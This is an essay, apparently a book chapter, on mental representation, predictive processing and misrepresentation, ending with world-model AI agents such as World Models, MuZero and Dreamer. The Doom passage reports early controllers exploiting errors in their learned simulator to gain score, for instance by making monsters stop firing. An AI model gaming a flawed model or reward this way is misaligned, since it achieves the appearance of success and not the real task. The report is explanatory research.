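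In *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics*, Facchin lists Morgan, Nirshberg and Shapiro, and himself as philosophers who have argued that structural representations and indicators may be the same thing. This could mean that neither kind represents anything, but it could also mean that some detectors are representations. In *Szaleństwo, a nie metoda*, a discussion of Gładziejewski's book on mental representation, Marcin Miłkowski moves toward the second conclusion by arguing that structural representations are not the only genuine ones.

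The rat in the yard still differs from the governor. The governor's arms are at only one angle at a time, and the linkage responds to that angle. In the rat, cutting the connection between l and t leaves every group firing at its own corner but prevents the rat from planning a route from the burrow to the food. The relation between two parts of the map has an effect of its own, and the rat can combine such relations into routes it has never taken. A critic can answer that the linkage is also sensitive to a relation, because it closes the valve further when the arms are wider apart. The difference may then be one of degree, but experiments can measure it. It is harder to settle by experiment whether the word "representation" should apply only at the rat's end of the scale. It is also disputed whether the generative models in predictive processing meet the four conditions, and perception is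 a better test of that than navigation.

### Failure and falsehood

An animal may detect that its action failed without detecting that its map was wrong, which is a separate problem for the error-detection condition. In Gillespie's maze, the rats learned that the rewarded arm had changed only when they went to the old one and found nothing. They then began to search elsewhere, so they had clearly registered a failure. But a trip can fail even when the map is accurate, for instance because the rat has misjudged where it started or someone has taken the food. It can also succeed with a wrong map, as it does for the rat that starts at the trough.

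Gładziejewski's defenders can reply that people usually check maps in this indirect way too. A hiker can't compare her map with the whole landscape, but when she follows it to a bridge and finds none, she compares what it led her to expect with what is there. On this reply, a failed expectation is evidence against the map that produced it, and an animal that responds to this evidence is detecting error.

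How the animal responds therefore matters. Suppose the rat with the false connection l–f meets the fence. If it only becomes less willing to leave the burrow, it has responded to a failure. If it drops l–f, keeps the other three connections and goes from the log to the trough next time, the correction fits the mistake. Lin and colleagues cite recordings from real rats that resemble this second response. When experimenters added new barriers to an arena, replay went round them while the place fields stayed the same, so the rats seem to have revised the routes between places but not the places themselves. However, a rat that perceives a new barrier may be updating its map before the map has misled it. A stricter test would use a barrier that the rat can't detect until it touches it, after its sequences have run through that spot.

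## A brain that takes a sheep for a dog: content and error in perception

A rat with a false connection in its map will eventually discover the error when it meets a fence, but someone who takes a distant sheep for a dog at dusk and walks on may never learn of the mistake. According to predictive processing, the walker's brain has used a generative model to infer the probable cause of a dim shape, and has settled on the wrong animal. Calling this a mistake requires explaining what makes a brain state about dogs and what standard it has failed to meet. Several philosophers think the generative model itself provides most of the explanation. Their critics think the brain is only well adjusted to its surroundings, and that describing it as forming "hypotheses" adds nothing.

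### Two pictures and one percept

Both eyes normally receive almost the same scene, but in experiments on binocular rivalry, researchers show a house to one eye and a face to the other. Although neither picture changes, people see the face for a few seconds, then the house, then the face again, rather than a stable mixture of the two. During a switch, patches of the hidden picture often appear and spread.

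Hohwy, Roepstorff and Friston (2008), in *Predictive coding explains binocular rivalry*, explain this as a competition between hypotheses about what is in front of the viewer. The hypothesis of a face and a house in the same place predicts the input best, but it has a tiny prior probability, because the brain has learned that two objects don't occupy one place at one time. With invented numbers, the competition looks like this:

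| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| A face | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| A house | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Both in the same place | 0.00001 | 0.8 | 0.000008 |

The face alone is 125 times as probable as the combination. The face and the house are equally probable, so a slightly higher prior for one is enough to determine which the person sees first.

The percept then alternates because the winning hypothesis explains only half of the input. While the person sees the face, the brain's predictions cancel the signals from the face, but those from the house remain as a large prediction error, and the brain has another hypothesis that would explain them. Hohwy and colleagues compare this to a landscape with two valleys, in which height stands for free energy. The brain can leave the "face" valley in two ways. It expects the world to change, so an unchanging hypothesis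 gradually becomes less probable and the valley gets shallower. Random neural activity can also push the brain over the ridge. In the "house" valley, the signals from the face are the ones left unexplained, and the process starts again.

On this account, rivalry should disappear when the two pictures make a plausible combination. Hohwy and colleagues use this idea to explain why consistent pictures, such as a mouth and a face without one, tend to fuse. The idea also fits a 1928 experiment in which each eye received half of one picture and half of another. People could still see the two complete pictures alternate, so the competition can't be only between the eyes.

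Other results suggest that the eyes do matter. When experimenters let one picture become dominant, faded both and swapped them between the eyes, the hidden picture became visible once it reached the eye that had been dominant. Hohwy and colleagues reply that the brain had predicted a gradual change and so was less likely to abandon that eye's signals. That may be right, but an account that can fit both kinds of result is hard to test. *Can hierarchical predictive coding explain binocular rivalry?* (2021) also argues that the account can't explain how rewards influence what people see, at least without modification.

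In older explanations, two groups of neurons inhibit each other and the active group tires. Hohwy and colleagues accept both processes but ask why a brain would have them. They answer that a brain gains by suppressing either the house or the face because the two hardly ever share a place. This gives scientists a good reason to describe the neurons in terms of what they respond to in the world. It doesn't yet show that the neurons represent anything, since a sceptic can say that a world without house-faces shaped a circuit whose neurons now just inhibit each other and tire.

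### The model as a map

Gładziejewski (2016), in *Predictive coding and representationalism*, tries to close this gap. He argues that the brain uses a generative model as a traveller uses a street map, and that the model therefore meets the same four conditions as the rat's map: similarity, guidance, decoupling and error detection.

He finds the similarity in three places. Each hidden variable in the model is linked to a pattern of expected sensations, as tigers are linked to roars and black stripes on orange. The variables influence one another over time as the corresponding things in the world do. The model also reflects how often the brain is likely to encounter each kind of thing, regardless of what it is sensing now.

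The model guides action because, in active inference, the brain moves the body by predicting the sensations of the movement. Gładziejewski argues for decoupling partly by comparing the model to a satellite navigation map. A driver uses the map while in contact with the city, but the map is still partly detached from the city because it prepares the driver for turns not yet in view. The brain also seems to use the same machinery to imagine absent things. Finally, failed predictions reveal errors. In Facchin's example, someone who expects the taste of coffee and gets a different taste has evidence that the drink isn't coffee.

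Gładziejewski distinguishes two ways a map can mislead someone. The map may be wrong about the terrain, or the traveller may be wrong about her place on it, like a visitor in Brooklyn who follows an accurate map of New York while believing she is in Upper Manhattan. Taking a sheep for a dog is usually an error of the second kind. The walker's model includes both animals and relates them correctly to wool, barking and farms, but her brain has picked the wrong animal.

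### Content from a place in the network

In *Content and misrepresentation in hierarchical generative models*, Kiefer and Hohwy (2018) argue that the brain's whole network of hypotheses represents the world by sharing some of its causal structure, and that each hypothesis gets its content from its role in the network. Similarly, a whole map resembles a town, but the dot that marks the church stands for it because of where the dot lies among the other marks, not because it looks like a church.

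Their example is a brain that hears a dog. When the "dog" hypothesis becomes active, the brain predicts barking. The prior probability of this hypothesis may depend on whether the setting is a farm or a city and whether it is day or dusk. Another hypothesis, that the owner is walking the dog, leads the brain to expect the barks to come from a changing direction. The "sheep" hypothesis has different connections, which make it about sheep. So nobody can settle the content of one hypothesis without settling the contents of the others.

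Philosophers call this a functional-role theory. Such theories usually explain content by the inferences a thinker makes, which needn't resemble anything in the world. Kiefer and Hohwy connect inference to resemblance through examples like the inference from "it's raining" to "the street is wet". Such inferences follow regularities in the world, so a network that makes enough of them will have a structure similar to its surroundings.

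The theory differs from teleosemantics, which links each state to the condition it has the function of indicating. Kiefer and Hohwy agree that a dog is usually present when a "dog" hypothesis is active, and that this correlation helps scientists work out the hypothesis's content. But they think the correlation results from the network's accuracy and isn't the source of its content. Part of their reason is that people can imagine finding a route through a city that doesn't exist. They conclude that a model primarily represents a possible world, and represents the actual surroundings only in special cases such as perception and action.

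They acknowledge that a model could never be wrong if it represented only the possible world that exactly matches its structure. Error requires an independent target, which may be the actual scene or a world described in a story. When the walker looks across the field, the target is presumably the field, because it is producing her sensations and she will act in it. That is a causal connection with the world, so explaining perceptual mistakes seems to require more than what is inside the network.

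The network does help with another problem. Facchin, in his paper on anti-representationalism, points out that a theory must exclude the content "dog or sheep" and also explain why the state is about an animal rather than a four-legged shape on the retina, which both animals can cause. If the state is about the shape, the sheep causes no error. Kiefer and Hohwy can reply that their "dog" hypothesis also predicts sounds and the effects of an owner's habits, and no shape on the retina has all these connections.

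### An error by the brain's own lights, and an error about the field

Kiefer and Hohwy measure two kinds of misrepresentation, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence for both:

Subjective: KL(q(h) || p(h|e))

Objective: KL(p(h|e) || c(h))

The subjective measure compares the brain's current answer, q, with the exact answer under its own generative model. The objective measure compares that exact answer with c(h), the probabilities determined by the actual causes in the environment.

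In the earlier example, the exact answer for the dim shape was 0.6 for a dog and 0.4 for a sheep, but the agent's guess was 0.8 and 0.2. The agent is more confident of a dog than its own model warrants, so the divergence of 0.092 nats is a subjective misrepresentation. The table adds three cases, and in all four the animal in the field is a sheep. The actual shares column gives the proportions of dogs and sheep among the animals that look like this. Every pair of figures lists dogs first.

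| Case | Guess q | Exact answer under the model | Actual shares | Subjective error | Objective error | Favoured animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.092 | 0 | Dog |
| Exact | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0 | 0 | Dog |
| Outdated model | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.14, 0.86 | 0 | 0.556 | Dog |
| Lucky | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.081 | 0 | Sheep |

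The agent with the outdated model still expects three-quarters of the animals to be dogs, although three-quarters are now sheep, so it reasons perfectly from a false assumption. The lucky agent identifies the animal correctly despite reasoning badly.

The exact agent has inverted its model perfectly, and the model fits the long-run facts, but the agent still favours a dog when it is looking at a sheep. Kiefer and Hohwy accept that this will happen, since even very probable hypotheses are sometimes false. They present their objective measure as one of *average* misrepresentation, and it does not easily extend to single cases. If we apply it to this one animal, c gives a dog a probability of zero, so the formula divides 0.6 by zero and the divergence is infinite. It would also be infinite for an agent that gave a dog only one chance in a million.

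We have to describe a single mistake more simply, by saying that the agent favours the hypothesis that there is a dog when there isn't one. But this requires the hypothesis to be about dogs already, and the divergences can't give it that content because they only compare probabilities. The network has to supply the content before the divergences can measure how inaccurate it is.

The claim that the subjective error is accessible from the animal's own perspective also needs qualification. The animal can reduce this error by lowering its free energy, but to find out how much of the 1.478 nats is error, it would need the total probability of the evidence, which a complex brain can't calculate.

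### Why matching the inputs is not enough

In 1983, Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski proposed a different measure, the divergence between the distribution of inputs that a network's model would generate and the distribution that the environment produces. The divergence is zero if the two distributions match.

Kiefer and Hohwy reject this as a measure of misrepresentation because different causes can produce the same inputs. For example, the dim shape appears with probability 0.25 in the original model. In a second model, half the animals are dogs, and a dog would look like this with probability 0.1 and a sheep with probability 0.4. The shape again appears with probability 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.25. If the only input is whether the shape appears, Hinton and Sejnowski's measure gives both models the same score. But on seeing the shape, an agent with the original model should assign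 a probability of 0.6 to the animal being a dog, while an agent with the second model should assign 0.2.

Kiefer and Hohwy's subjective measure covers hypotheses as well as inputs, but it doesn't identify the better model either, because each agent can score zero by inverting its own model exactly. Only the objective measure distinguishes their models, and no agent can apply it, because that would require independent knowledge of the facts.

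So the theory depends on the claim that learning makes the subjective and objective standards agree. Kiefer and Hohwy argue that the world supervises the brain through the senses, and that in real cases there is a negligible chance of finding a different set of causes that generates the same inputs. This is plausible for rich inputs. An agent that also hears the animals, sees them move and walks up to them will soon get evidence that distinguishes the two models. The claim is less plausible for causes that a creature rarely meets or can't investigate.

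Kiefer and Hohwy think that a young child with a single hypothesis covering both dogs and sheep makes a mistake. A simple causal theory implies that the child doesn't, because "dog-or-sheep" is true of every sheep. If the dogs in some region are about 40 centimetres tall and the sheep about 80, a brain that treats them as one kind will, on Kiefer and Hohwy's account, fit a single bell curve to the heights. If the two are equally common, the curve will peak near 60 centimetres, and the child will have false expectations because hardly any of the animals are that tall. A brain with separate hypotheses for dogs and sheep can be unsure which it is seeing without making this error.

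They conclude that there is no deep difference between ignorance and structural misrepresentation. This avoids the disjunction problem but conflicts somewhat with common sense. Everyone's categories miss some real differences, so by this standard everyone misrepresents nearly everything to some degree. We would ordinarily say that a child who can't yet tell dogs from sheep knows too little about them, and would call the child wrong only if she insisted that the sheep would bark.

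### Biases without content

The philosopher Nico Orlandi denies that the parts of a predictive system represent anything. As Kiefer and Hohwy report the argument, priors and likelihoods are features of the visual system that incline it towards some responses. They aren't like maps, pictures or sentences, and being accurate or inaccurate isn't central to what they do. For instance, more neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to vertical and horizontal edges than to slanting ones, which are also less common in natural scenes. This makes the system better at handling typical scenes. But a bicycle that pulls to the left doesn't represent the road as bending left, and one may say the same about a visual system biased towards vertical edges.

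Orlandi also doubts that the brain faces as hard a problem as predictive processing assumes. Studies of natural scenes show that light reaching the eye has much regular structure. If a pattern on the retina nearly always comes from the edge of an object, a brain that simply responds to the pattern will nearly always be right, without having to choose among thousands of hypotheses.

Kiefer and Hohwy agree that a single prior is not a map. In their view, the whole network is the representation, so the fact that its parts look like biases when taken alone doesn't count against them. They also think Orlandi's explanation is incomplete, because the fact that edges usually cause a certain pattern doesn't explain how a brain comes to respond to the pattern as an edge. On their account, the brain does so because its model has acquired the structure of the causes.

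The reply shows that Orlandi's argument doesn't refute their theory, but it doesn't show that every visual process needs such a model. Where the input is unambiguous, evolution could have built in the right response. Their case is stronger where the same input calls for different responses in different contexts, as when the walker sees a dim shape first in a sheep pasture and then outside a kennel. A fixed bias towards either animal would be wrong in one of those places.

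### Numbers that could be about anything

Wiese, in *What are the contents of representations in predictive processing?*, accepts that generative models are representations but asks how much we can learn about their content from the mathematics. He borrows a distinction from the philosopher Frances Egan, whose example is a cash register. When a customer buys an apple for one euro and a pear for one euro, the machine enters two states that represent the number 1, then one that represents the number 2. Egan calls this mathematical content. The numbers are also prices of fruit, which she calls cognitive content, and the rules of addition don't include that fact.

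Predictive processing has the same gap. Kiefer and Hohwy describe how a system with bell-curve uncertainty should revise an estimate:

new estimate = old estimate + [sensory precision ÷ (prior precision + sensory precision)] × prediction error

Suppose an agent expects an animal to be 60 centimetres tall, with a precision of 3, and the agent's eyes indicate 80 centimetres, with a precision of 1. The error is 20 and its weight is 1/4, so the estimate rises by 5 to 65. This is the exact Bayesian answer, but the calculation would be the same if the numbers were the angles of an arm instead of heights. Wiese points out that Rick Grush's older theory of motor control, in which the brain runs an inner simulation of the body, uses the same kinds of estimates, predictions and errors.

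None of the numbers in the calculation is a probability, either. Wiese uses a similar formula to correct Gładziejewski, who says that the model encodes likelihoods and prior probabilities. A brain may encode them, but predictive processing doesn't require it. The brain does need a function that turns an estimated cause into an expected sensation. Wiese thinks we should look in such functions for any structural similarity between the model and the world.

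Egan treats cognitive content as a gloss that scientists add to suit their purposes. Wiese doesn't think this follows, because the mathematics always rules out some interpretations. Someone who saw the register produce 2 from two items at one euro might suppose that it doubles the first price, but if the second item costs three euros, a register that adds will produce 4, not 2. The more complex and specific the model, the fewer interpretations fit, and a very detailed model might leave almost none. Wiese says most current models in predictive processing are too general to narrow the range much, so a successful model of how someone sees a sheep is only weak evidence for any particular account of what her brain represents.

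### Looking for the vehicle

To show that a generative model resembles the world, Gładziejewski describes it as a Bayesian network, a graph whose nodes stand for variables and whose arrows show which variables depend on which. Such a graph can easily match the causes in a field. But Facchin objects that a graph is a mathematical object, whereas the vehicle of a representation has to be physical. A graph also can't make muscles move, so if the graph is what resembles the world, something else must guide action.

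Facchin argues that the graphs neuroscientists have matched to the cortex show how signals pass between its parts. They aren't graphs of sheep, dogs or anything else outside the brain, so they don't support the argument that the brain resembles the world because it resembles a graph that does.

Artificial neural networks don't seem to help, even though they are physical systems when someone builds or runs them, and some of them learn generative models. They store what they learn in the strengths of their connections, and what they store overlaps. A network trained on dogs, and then on dogs and sheep together, uses the same connections for both. No single connection corresponds to one fact about dogs, but O'Brien and Opie's definition of structural similarity requires a one-to-one match. Relaxing the definition would bring back the disjunction problem, because a connection that stood for a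 fact about dogs and a fact about sheep would count as accurate if either was true. Facchin adds that we can't ignore the connections, since a network becomes more accurate by changing them.

This problem is serious for anyone who looks for content in individual connections, but less so for Kiefer and Hohwy. Facchin reads the nodes of their network as patterns of activity and the arrows as causal relations between those patterns. The "dog" pattern's tendency to produce the "bark" pattern may depend on thousands of connections, each of which also contributes to other tendencies. But it is still a single relation, and it can correspond to the single fact that dogs bark.

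Facchin grants that this proposal can give each pattern a definite content, but raises two other objections. First, if the representation is the whole network, it is always in causal contact with the world, so it is never decoupled from it. Second, if the causal relations between patterns are part of the representation, they can't also be the inferences that the brain performs *on* the representation.

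Neither objection seems decisive. Gładziejewski's satellite navigation map is in constant contact with the city but is still partly detached, because it guides the driver towards turns she can't see. As for inference, the pulleys of Kelvin's tide predictor both modelled the tides and calculated the water level, with no separate mechanism to read the model. But Facchin is right that defenders of generative models in perception still need to identify the physical parts that stand for dogs, sheep and the relations between them. Researchers have done this for places by recording place cells and matching them to locations.

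### Is the brain cut off from the world?

Jakob Hohwy concludes that if the brain does contain such a model, the brain is in an important sense secluded from the world. It has only its model and the activity of its sense organs, and has to infer everything else. Dolega, in *Moderate Predictive Processing*, quotes his description of the model as "an internal mirror of nature". Andy Clark accepts predictive processing but rejects this picture. In his view, perception gives an animal a grip on the world for action, and much of what the animal does needs no detailed inner copy.

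A baseball fielder illustrates Clark's point. The fielder can catch a high ball by running so that its image keeps rising at a steady rate, without estimating its speed and direction or working out where it will land. The fielder then arrives at the right place without ever having represented it. Clark doesn't deny that people also plan and reason with inner models. He suggests that the brain switches between rich models and quick routines according to which is likely to work better.

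Dolega doubts that predictive processing leaves room for routines without a model. In its usual form, the signal that travels up from the senses carries only the difference between the input and the prediction. A system can't use a difference of 20 centimetres if it has no record of what it predicted, so even the lowest levels must estimate causes beyond themselves. But each level of the brain's model predicts the activity of the level just below it, so Dolega also asks Hohwy's side why a high level should represent a dog and not merely the state of that lower level.

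Kiefer and Hohwy's theory suggests an answer, since in it the contents of a level depend on the whole network and not just on the level it predicts. Dolega thinks the two camps disagree mainly about what the models represent, and much less about whether they function as representations. He recommends moderation because predictive processing doesn't yet include an agreed way to determine what the models represent.

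Hohwy seems right that the brain is secluded in the evidence it gets. The walker can go closer to check whether the animal is a dog, but what she learns there also reaches her brain through her senses. It doesn't follow that her brain is in touch only with its own states. A detective who never saw the crime depends entirely on traces and testimony, but still has suspicions about the murderer. Clark's point about action also holds, since an agent that can move gets much better evidence than one that can only wait for it. Experiments are needed to find out how much of this evidence goes into a detailed model, and the answer may differ between catching a ball and recognising a sheep.

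### Useful fictions and mixed cases

Someone can use the language of hypotheses without believing that the brain contains any. Facchin separates the claim that our best explanations of the mind need representations from the claim that brains contain them. A fictionalist accepts the first and denies the second. The philosopher Adrian Downey has proposed a fictionalist reading of predictive processing. On this view, a neuroscientist who says that the brain "takes the sheep for a dog" resembles an engineer who treats a surface as frictionless. The neuroscientist's description is false, but it helps people see how the brain's activity relates to its surroundings.

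Fictionalism fits Watt's governor well, but it fits a brain less well if the brain, like the ship's autopilot, has a separate state that carries its estimate and affects its behavior. The fictionalist could still deny that this state has content, but would then have to explain why we can use the fiction to identify a real part of the brain and correctly predict the effects of changing it.

In a later paper, *Predictive processing, implicit and explicit*, Gładziejewski argues that the brain contains both sorts. His example of a merely implicit prediction comes from the retina. Some of its cells fire when the light at the centre of a small patch differs from the light around it. Neighbouring points in natural scenes usually have similar brightness, so one can say that the cell "predicts" a uniform patch and signals an error when the patch isn't uniform. But no signal in this circuit returns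 to revise a guess, and the cell doesn't estimate what caused the light. It saves capacity in the optic nerve by leaving out what is predictable. Gładziejewski compares this to Daniel Dennett's example of a chess program that "wants" to get its queen out early, although no part of the program contains that aim.

An explicit model has identifiable parts for the prior expectation, the current estimate and the function that turns the estimate into a predicted signal. The system uses prediction errors to correct the estimate. Where the brain has such a model, Gładziejewski stands by his 2016 argument and says that the brain represents and infers. In other cases, he thinks that Orlandi and Downey may well be right.

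Gładziejewski suggests that vision may combine biases with an explicit model. Signals first sweep forward through the visual system in about 150 milliseconds, which is enough for quick recognition of objects. Signals then travel back from higher areas, and people need this phase to interpret complicated scenes using what they know. If the forward sweep relies on biases and the later phase on an explicit model, the walker at dusk could go wrong in two ways. She might recoil from the shape because her visual system is biased towards dogs, in which case her reaction is out of place but her brain need not have represented anything falsely. Or her brain might form an estimate that there is a dog, hold it until the animal bleats, and then revise it. Only in the second case would her brain literally have taken a sheep for a dog. Gładziejewski calls this division speculative, and neuroscientists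 would have to find the separate estimate to tell which had happened.

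## AI agents that plan inside a learned simulator

Neuroscientists have to search a brain for a separate estimate, but engineers have built some AI agents with a separate predictor that they can run, alter or disconnect. These agents plainly have models. What the engineers trained the models to predict largely determines what they are about and what would make them wrong. Other agents have only a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. A theorem from 2025 shows that an outsider can still work out how such an agent's world behaves from the agent's choices alone, if the agent is good at enough tasks. It is less clear that the agent itself represents that world.

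### Practising in a dream

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) built an agent from three parts. An encoder, V, compresses each video frame into a short list of numbers, z. A predictor, M, takes the current z, the agent's action and its own memory h of earlier frames, and gives a probability distribution over the next z. A controller, C, chooses actions from z and h. Nearly all the agent's complexity is in V and M. For the shooting game Doom, V had about 4.4 million parameters, M had 1.7 million and C had 1,088.

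They first tried the design on a car-racing game. A controller that received only z wobbled, missed sharp corners and averaged 632 points. When the controller also received h, which carries information about M's predictions, the average rose to 906, just above the 900 that counts as solving the game. This agent used only M's current state and never ran M forward to compare possible futures.

In the Doom experiment, M replaced the game for training the controller. The player has to dodge fireballs that monsters throw across a room, and the score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 rounds of random play and trained V and M on the recordings. M also learned to predict whether the player would die in the next frame. To simulate the game, M received an action, produced the next z and used that as its next input. An evolutionary algorithm tested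 controllers in this "dream" and favoured those that survived longest.

Some early controllers survived by exploiting M's mistakes. Their movements stopped the monsters from firing or put out fireballs as they formed, which no movement can do in the real game. They had found situations very different from the recorded ones, where M's errors helped them. They could also read M's memory directly, like a player who can see a game's internal variables. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the episode under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game".

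To fix this, Ha and Schmidhuber made the dream less predictable. M's distribution can have several peaks, such as one in which a monster fires and one in which it doesn't. A setting called the temperature controls how much chance affects the choice between them. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in 100 rounds of the real game.

| Temperature | Average score in the dream | Average score in Doom |
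|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | – | 210 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the learned simulator, M, never switches to the mode in which a fireball forms, so the monsters don't shoot, whatever the agent does. A controller trained at this setting gets an almost perfect score in the simulator but does slightly worse than random play in Doom itself. A controller trained at 1.15 easily passes the 750 steps in Doom that count as solving the task.

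The way the agent uses M favours reading M as about the game, and not only about V's codes. The controller that trains in the dream goes on to act in Doom, where its survival depends on real fireballs. One might still say that M is only about the codes, since those are all it predicts, and Dolega raised the same doubt about the higher levels of a predictive brain. The missing fireballs don't settle the question. They would be errors on either reading, because the codes of real frames contain fireballs too.

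The agent meets three of Gładziejewski's four conditions more clearly than the rat does. M's states follow one another roughly as situations in the game do, and the simulated player even stops at walls. The decoupling is strong because the controller trains with the game switched off. The table also provides evidence of guidance that is missing for the rat's sequences, because Ha and Schmidhuber changed how M ran and the controller then behaved differently in the real game. The agent does worst on error detection. Training on the recordings reduced M's errors, but the agent can't detect the remaining ones from within the dream. For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber propose that the agent alternate between playing the real game and retraining M, and seek out situations that M predicts badly.

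M learned its distribution at a temperature of 1, so the dream at 1.15 is presumably a less faithful copy of Doom, yet it produced the best controller. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines a model's error as its gap from the true environment, "judged by its effect on planning rather than by its statistical fit". By that definition, raising the temperature made M more accurate. It seems clearer to separate accuracy from usefulness, since harder practice can improve a controller without making the model more accurate. The simulated bacteria also climbed well with inaccurate models.

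### MuZero: a model of prospects

M had to predict everything that V encoded, including details with no bearing on survival. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, dropped this requirement in MuZero, a game-playing program from the company DeepMind. Its predecessor AlphaZero used the rules of the game to look ahead. Given a position and a legal move, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the game engine supplied the exact next position. MuZero learns a substitute made of three functions:

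- **h** turns the observations so far into a hidden state.
- **g** takes a hidden state and a possible action, and gives a predicted reward and the next hidden state.
- **f** takes a hidden state and gives a policy, which rates the available actions, and a value, which is the total reward to expect from then on.

Before each move, MuZero applies h once and then uses g and f to explore hypothetical sequences of moves. It runs 800 such simulations per move in board games and 50 per search in Atari video games. During training, it follows games it has actually played for five steps at a time and reduces the sum

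loss = Σ (reward error + value error + policy error) + penalty for large weights

MuZero's reward prediction is trained to match the reward it received, and its policy prediction is trained to match the choice its search produced. In board games, its value prediction is trained to match the final result.

MuZero's training loss does not require its hidden states to match the board. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that a hidden state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it". The aim is a value-equivalent model, in which a sequence of imagined actions earns the same total reward as it would in the real environment from the same starting point. For example, two screens of a video game might differ only in whether a background star is twinkling, which never affects play. MuZero can give both screens the same hidden state without error, whereas a model that had to reconstruct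 the screen would need to distinguish them.

MuZero played chess and shogi as well as AlphaZero, and Go slightly better. It also beat the best earlier model-free agent in 42 of 57 Atari games. In Go, it matched a search that used the exact rules when both had ten seconds per move, even though MuZero had trained with about a tenth of a second. This suggests that its simulated games stayed fairly close to real ones, since longer searches should otherwise have made its play worse.

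On a teleosemantic theory, MuZero's hidden states get their content from what training selected them to do, which was to predict rewards, values and good moves, so they are about the agent's prospects. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, a value of 0.4 is correct when games from that position average 0.4. A single loss doesn't make it wrong. The average also depends on how well MuZero plays. If its play improves, an old value can become false even though the position and the rules haven't changed, so the value is partly about the player.

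He (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, found that MuZero's model generalises poorly when it evaluates ways of playing that it hasn't met, which limits how much further planning can improve its play. The policy reduces the problem by steering the search towards actions for which the model is more accurate. This weakness fits the reading above, because a model of the rules alone would work equally well for good and bad players.

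The hidden states might still contain the board, because a network that confused many positions would be poor at evaluating many different continuations. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) describes MuZero agents trained together with a decoder, a network that reconstructs the observation from the hidden state. These agents played slightly better than ordinary MuZero at 9×9 Go and Gomoku, with ratings of 1,089 and 1,049 against 1,000, and the results in Atari games varied. Hidden states can therefore contain the board without harming play in those two games. This is weak evidence that ordinary MuZero's states contain it, because training with the decoder favored states from which the board could be reconstructed.

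MuZero can also act without consulting its model of what happens next. In Atari, it played well with a single simulation, which means it chose moves from the policy alone. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the policy had by then absorbed the benefits of search. An engineer who finds a predictor inside an agent therefore still has to check whether a particular action depended on it.

### Dreamer: predicting the whole scene

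The Dreamer agents return to practising in imagination. Adapting earlier methods to a new domain took much expert work, so Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, presented Dreamer 3 as one algorithm for many kinds of task. Later that year, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, tested the next version, Dreamer 4, in Minecraft, a video game in which players dig up materials and make tools from them.

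Dreamer 4 has a tokenizer that compresses video and a dynamics model that predicts the next compressed frame from earlier frames and from mouse and keyboard actions. Each prediction starts as random noise, which the dynamics model cleans up in four passes. Because every predicted frame becomes an input for the next, small mistakes can accumulate. Hafner and colleagues add a little noise to the past frames to make the model more robust to errors in its own output.

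Dreamer 4 trains in three stages. The model first learns from videos, most of which can lack any record of the player's actions. It then learns to predict the actions and rewards that go with particular tasks. Finally, the engineers freeze the model, and the policy improves by trial and error on sequences the model generates. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft without practicing in the game. The task takes more than 20,000 actions, and Dreamer 4 used a hundredth as much data as VPT, OpenAI's earlier offline agent.

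The model is trained to predict what the player would see, so it can be wrong about far more than MuZero's model can. It is wrong if a block survives a blow that would break it in the game, and also if the grass is the wrong shade. Zenke Lab's *New paper* (2026) warns that reconstructing images can make an agent concentrate on visually rich details that don't matter to its task. The lab's variant, Dreamer-CDP, learns a world model without reconstructing pixels. According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from a team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a model may infer what matters for a decision but produce poor images, while a video generator may produce striking images of the future but lose track of hidden facts, such as what is in a closed chest.

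| Agent | What its model has to predict | How the agent uses the model | An example of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom agent | The next compressed frame, and whether the player dies | It trains its controller in the model | Monsters never shoot |
| MuZero | Reward, value and policy | It searches ahead before a move | A losing position gets a high value |
| Dreamer 4 | The next compressed frame, and later rewards | It improves its policy in the model | A block survives a blow that should break it |

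Dreamer 4 also keeps the agent's predictions separate from its task. The part that chooses actions can read the predictor's states, but the predictor can't read the part that receives the task. If it could, it might learn that diamonds tend to appear when the task is to find diamonds. The predictor's forecasts can depend on the agent's actions, but not directly on its task.

In active inference, by contrast, goals are part of the generative model. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, argue that such a model still separates beliefs from desires, because it encodes beliefs as probabilities of hidden states and desires as prior preferences over observations. They conclude that the model's architecture encodes intentionality, by which they mean the capacity to act on beliefs and desires, not aboutness. Keeping the variables separate makes it easy to see which number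 led to which action. But a programmer's label, such as "left arm of the maze", doesn't give a variable its content, just as the labels "dog" and "sheep" didn't.

Dreamer 4 reduces the risk of the Doom agent's mistake by penalising its policy for moving too far from the recorded behaviour. This should keep the agent mostly in situations that its model predicts well, as MuZero's policy does during a search. The risk will matter more in robots, because a robot that had learned to exploit a flaw in its model would repeat the mistake with real objects. Embo (2026), a company whose team includes makers of Dreamer, announced in November 2026 that it is building a robot "brain" that practises motor skills in imagined scenarios.

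### Reading a world from an agent's choices

Many capable agents have no separate predictor. But in *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that, in one sense, an agent can't become good at a wide range of tasks without learning a model.

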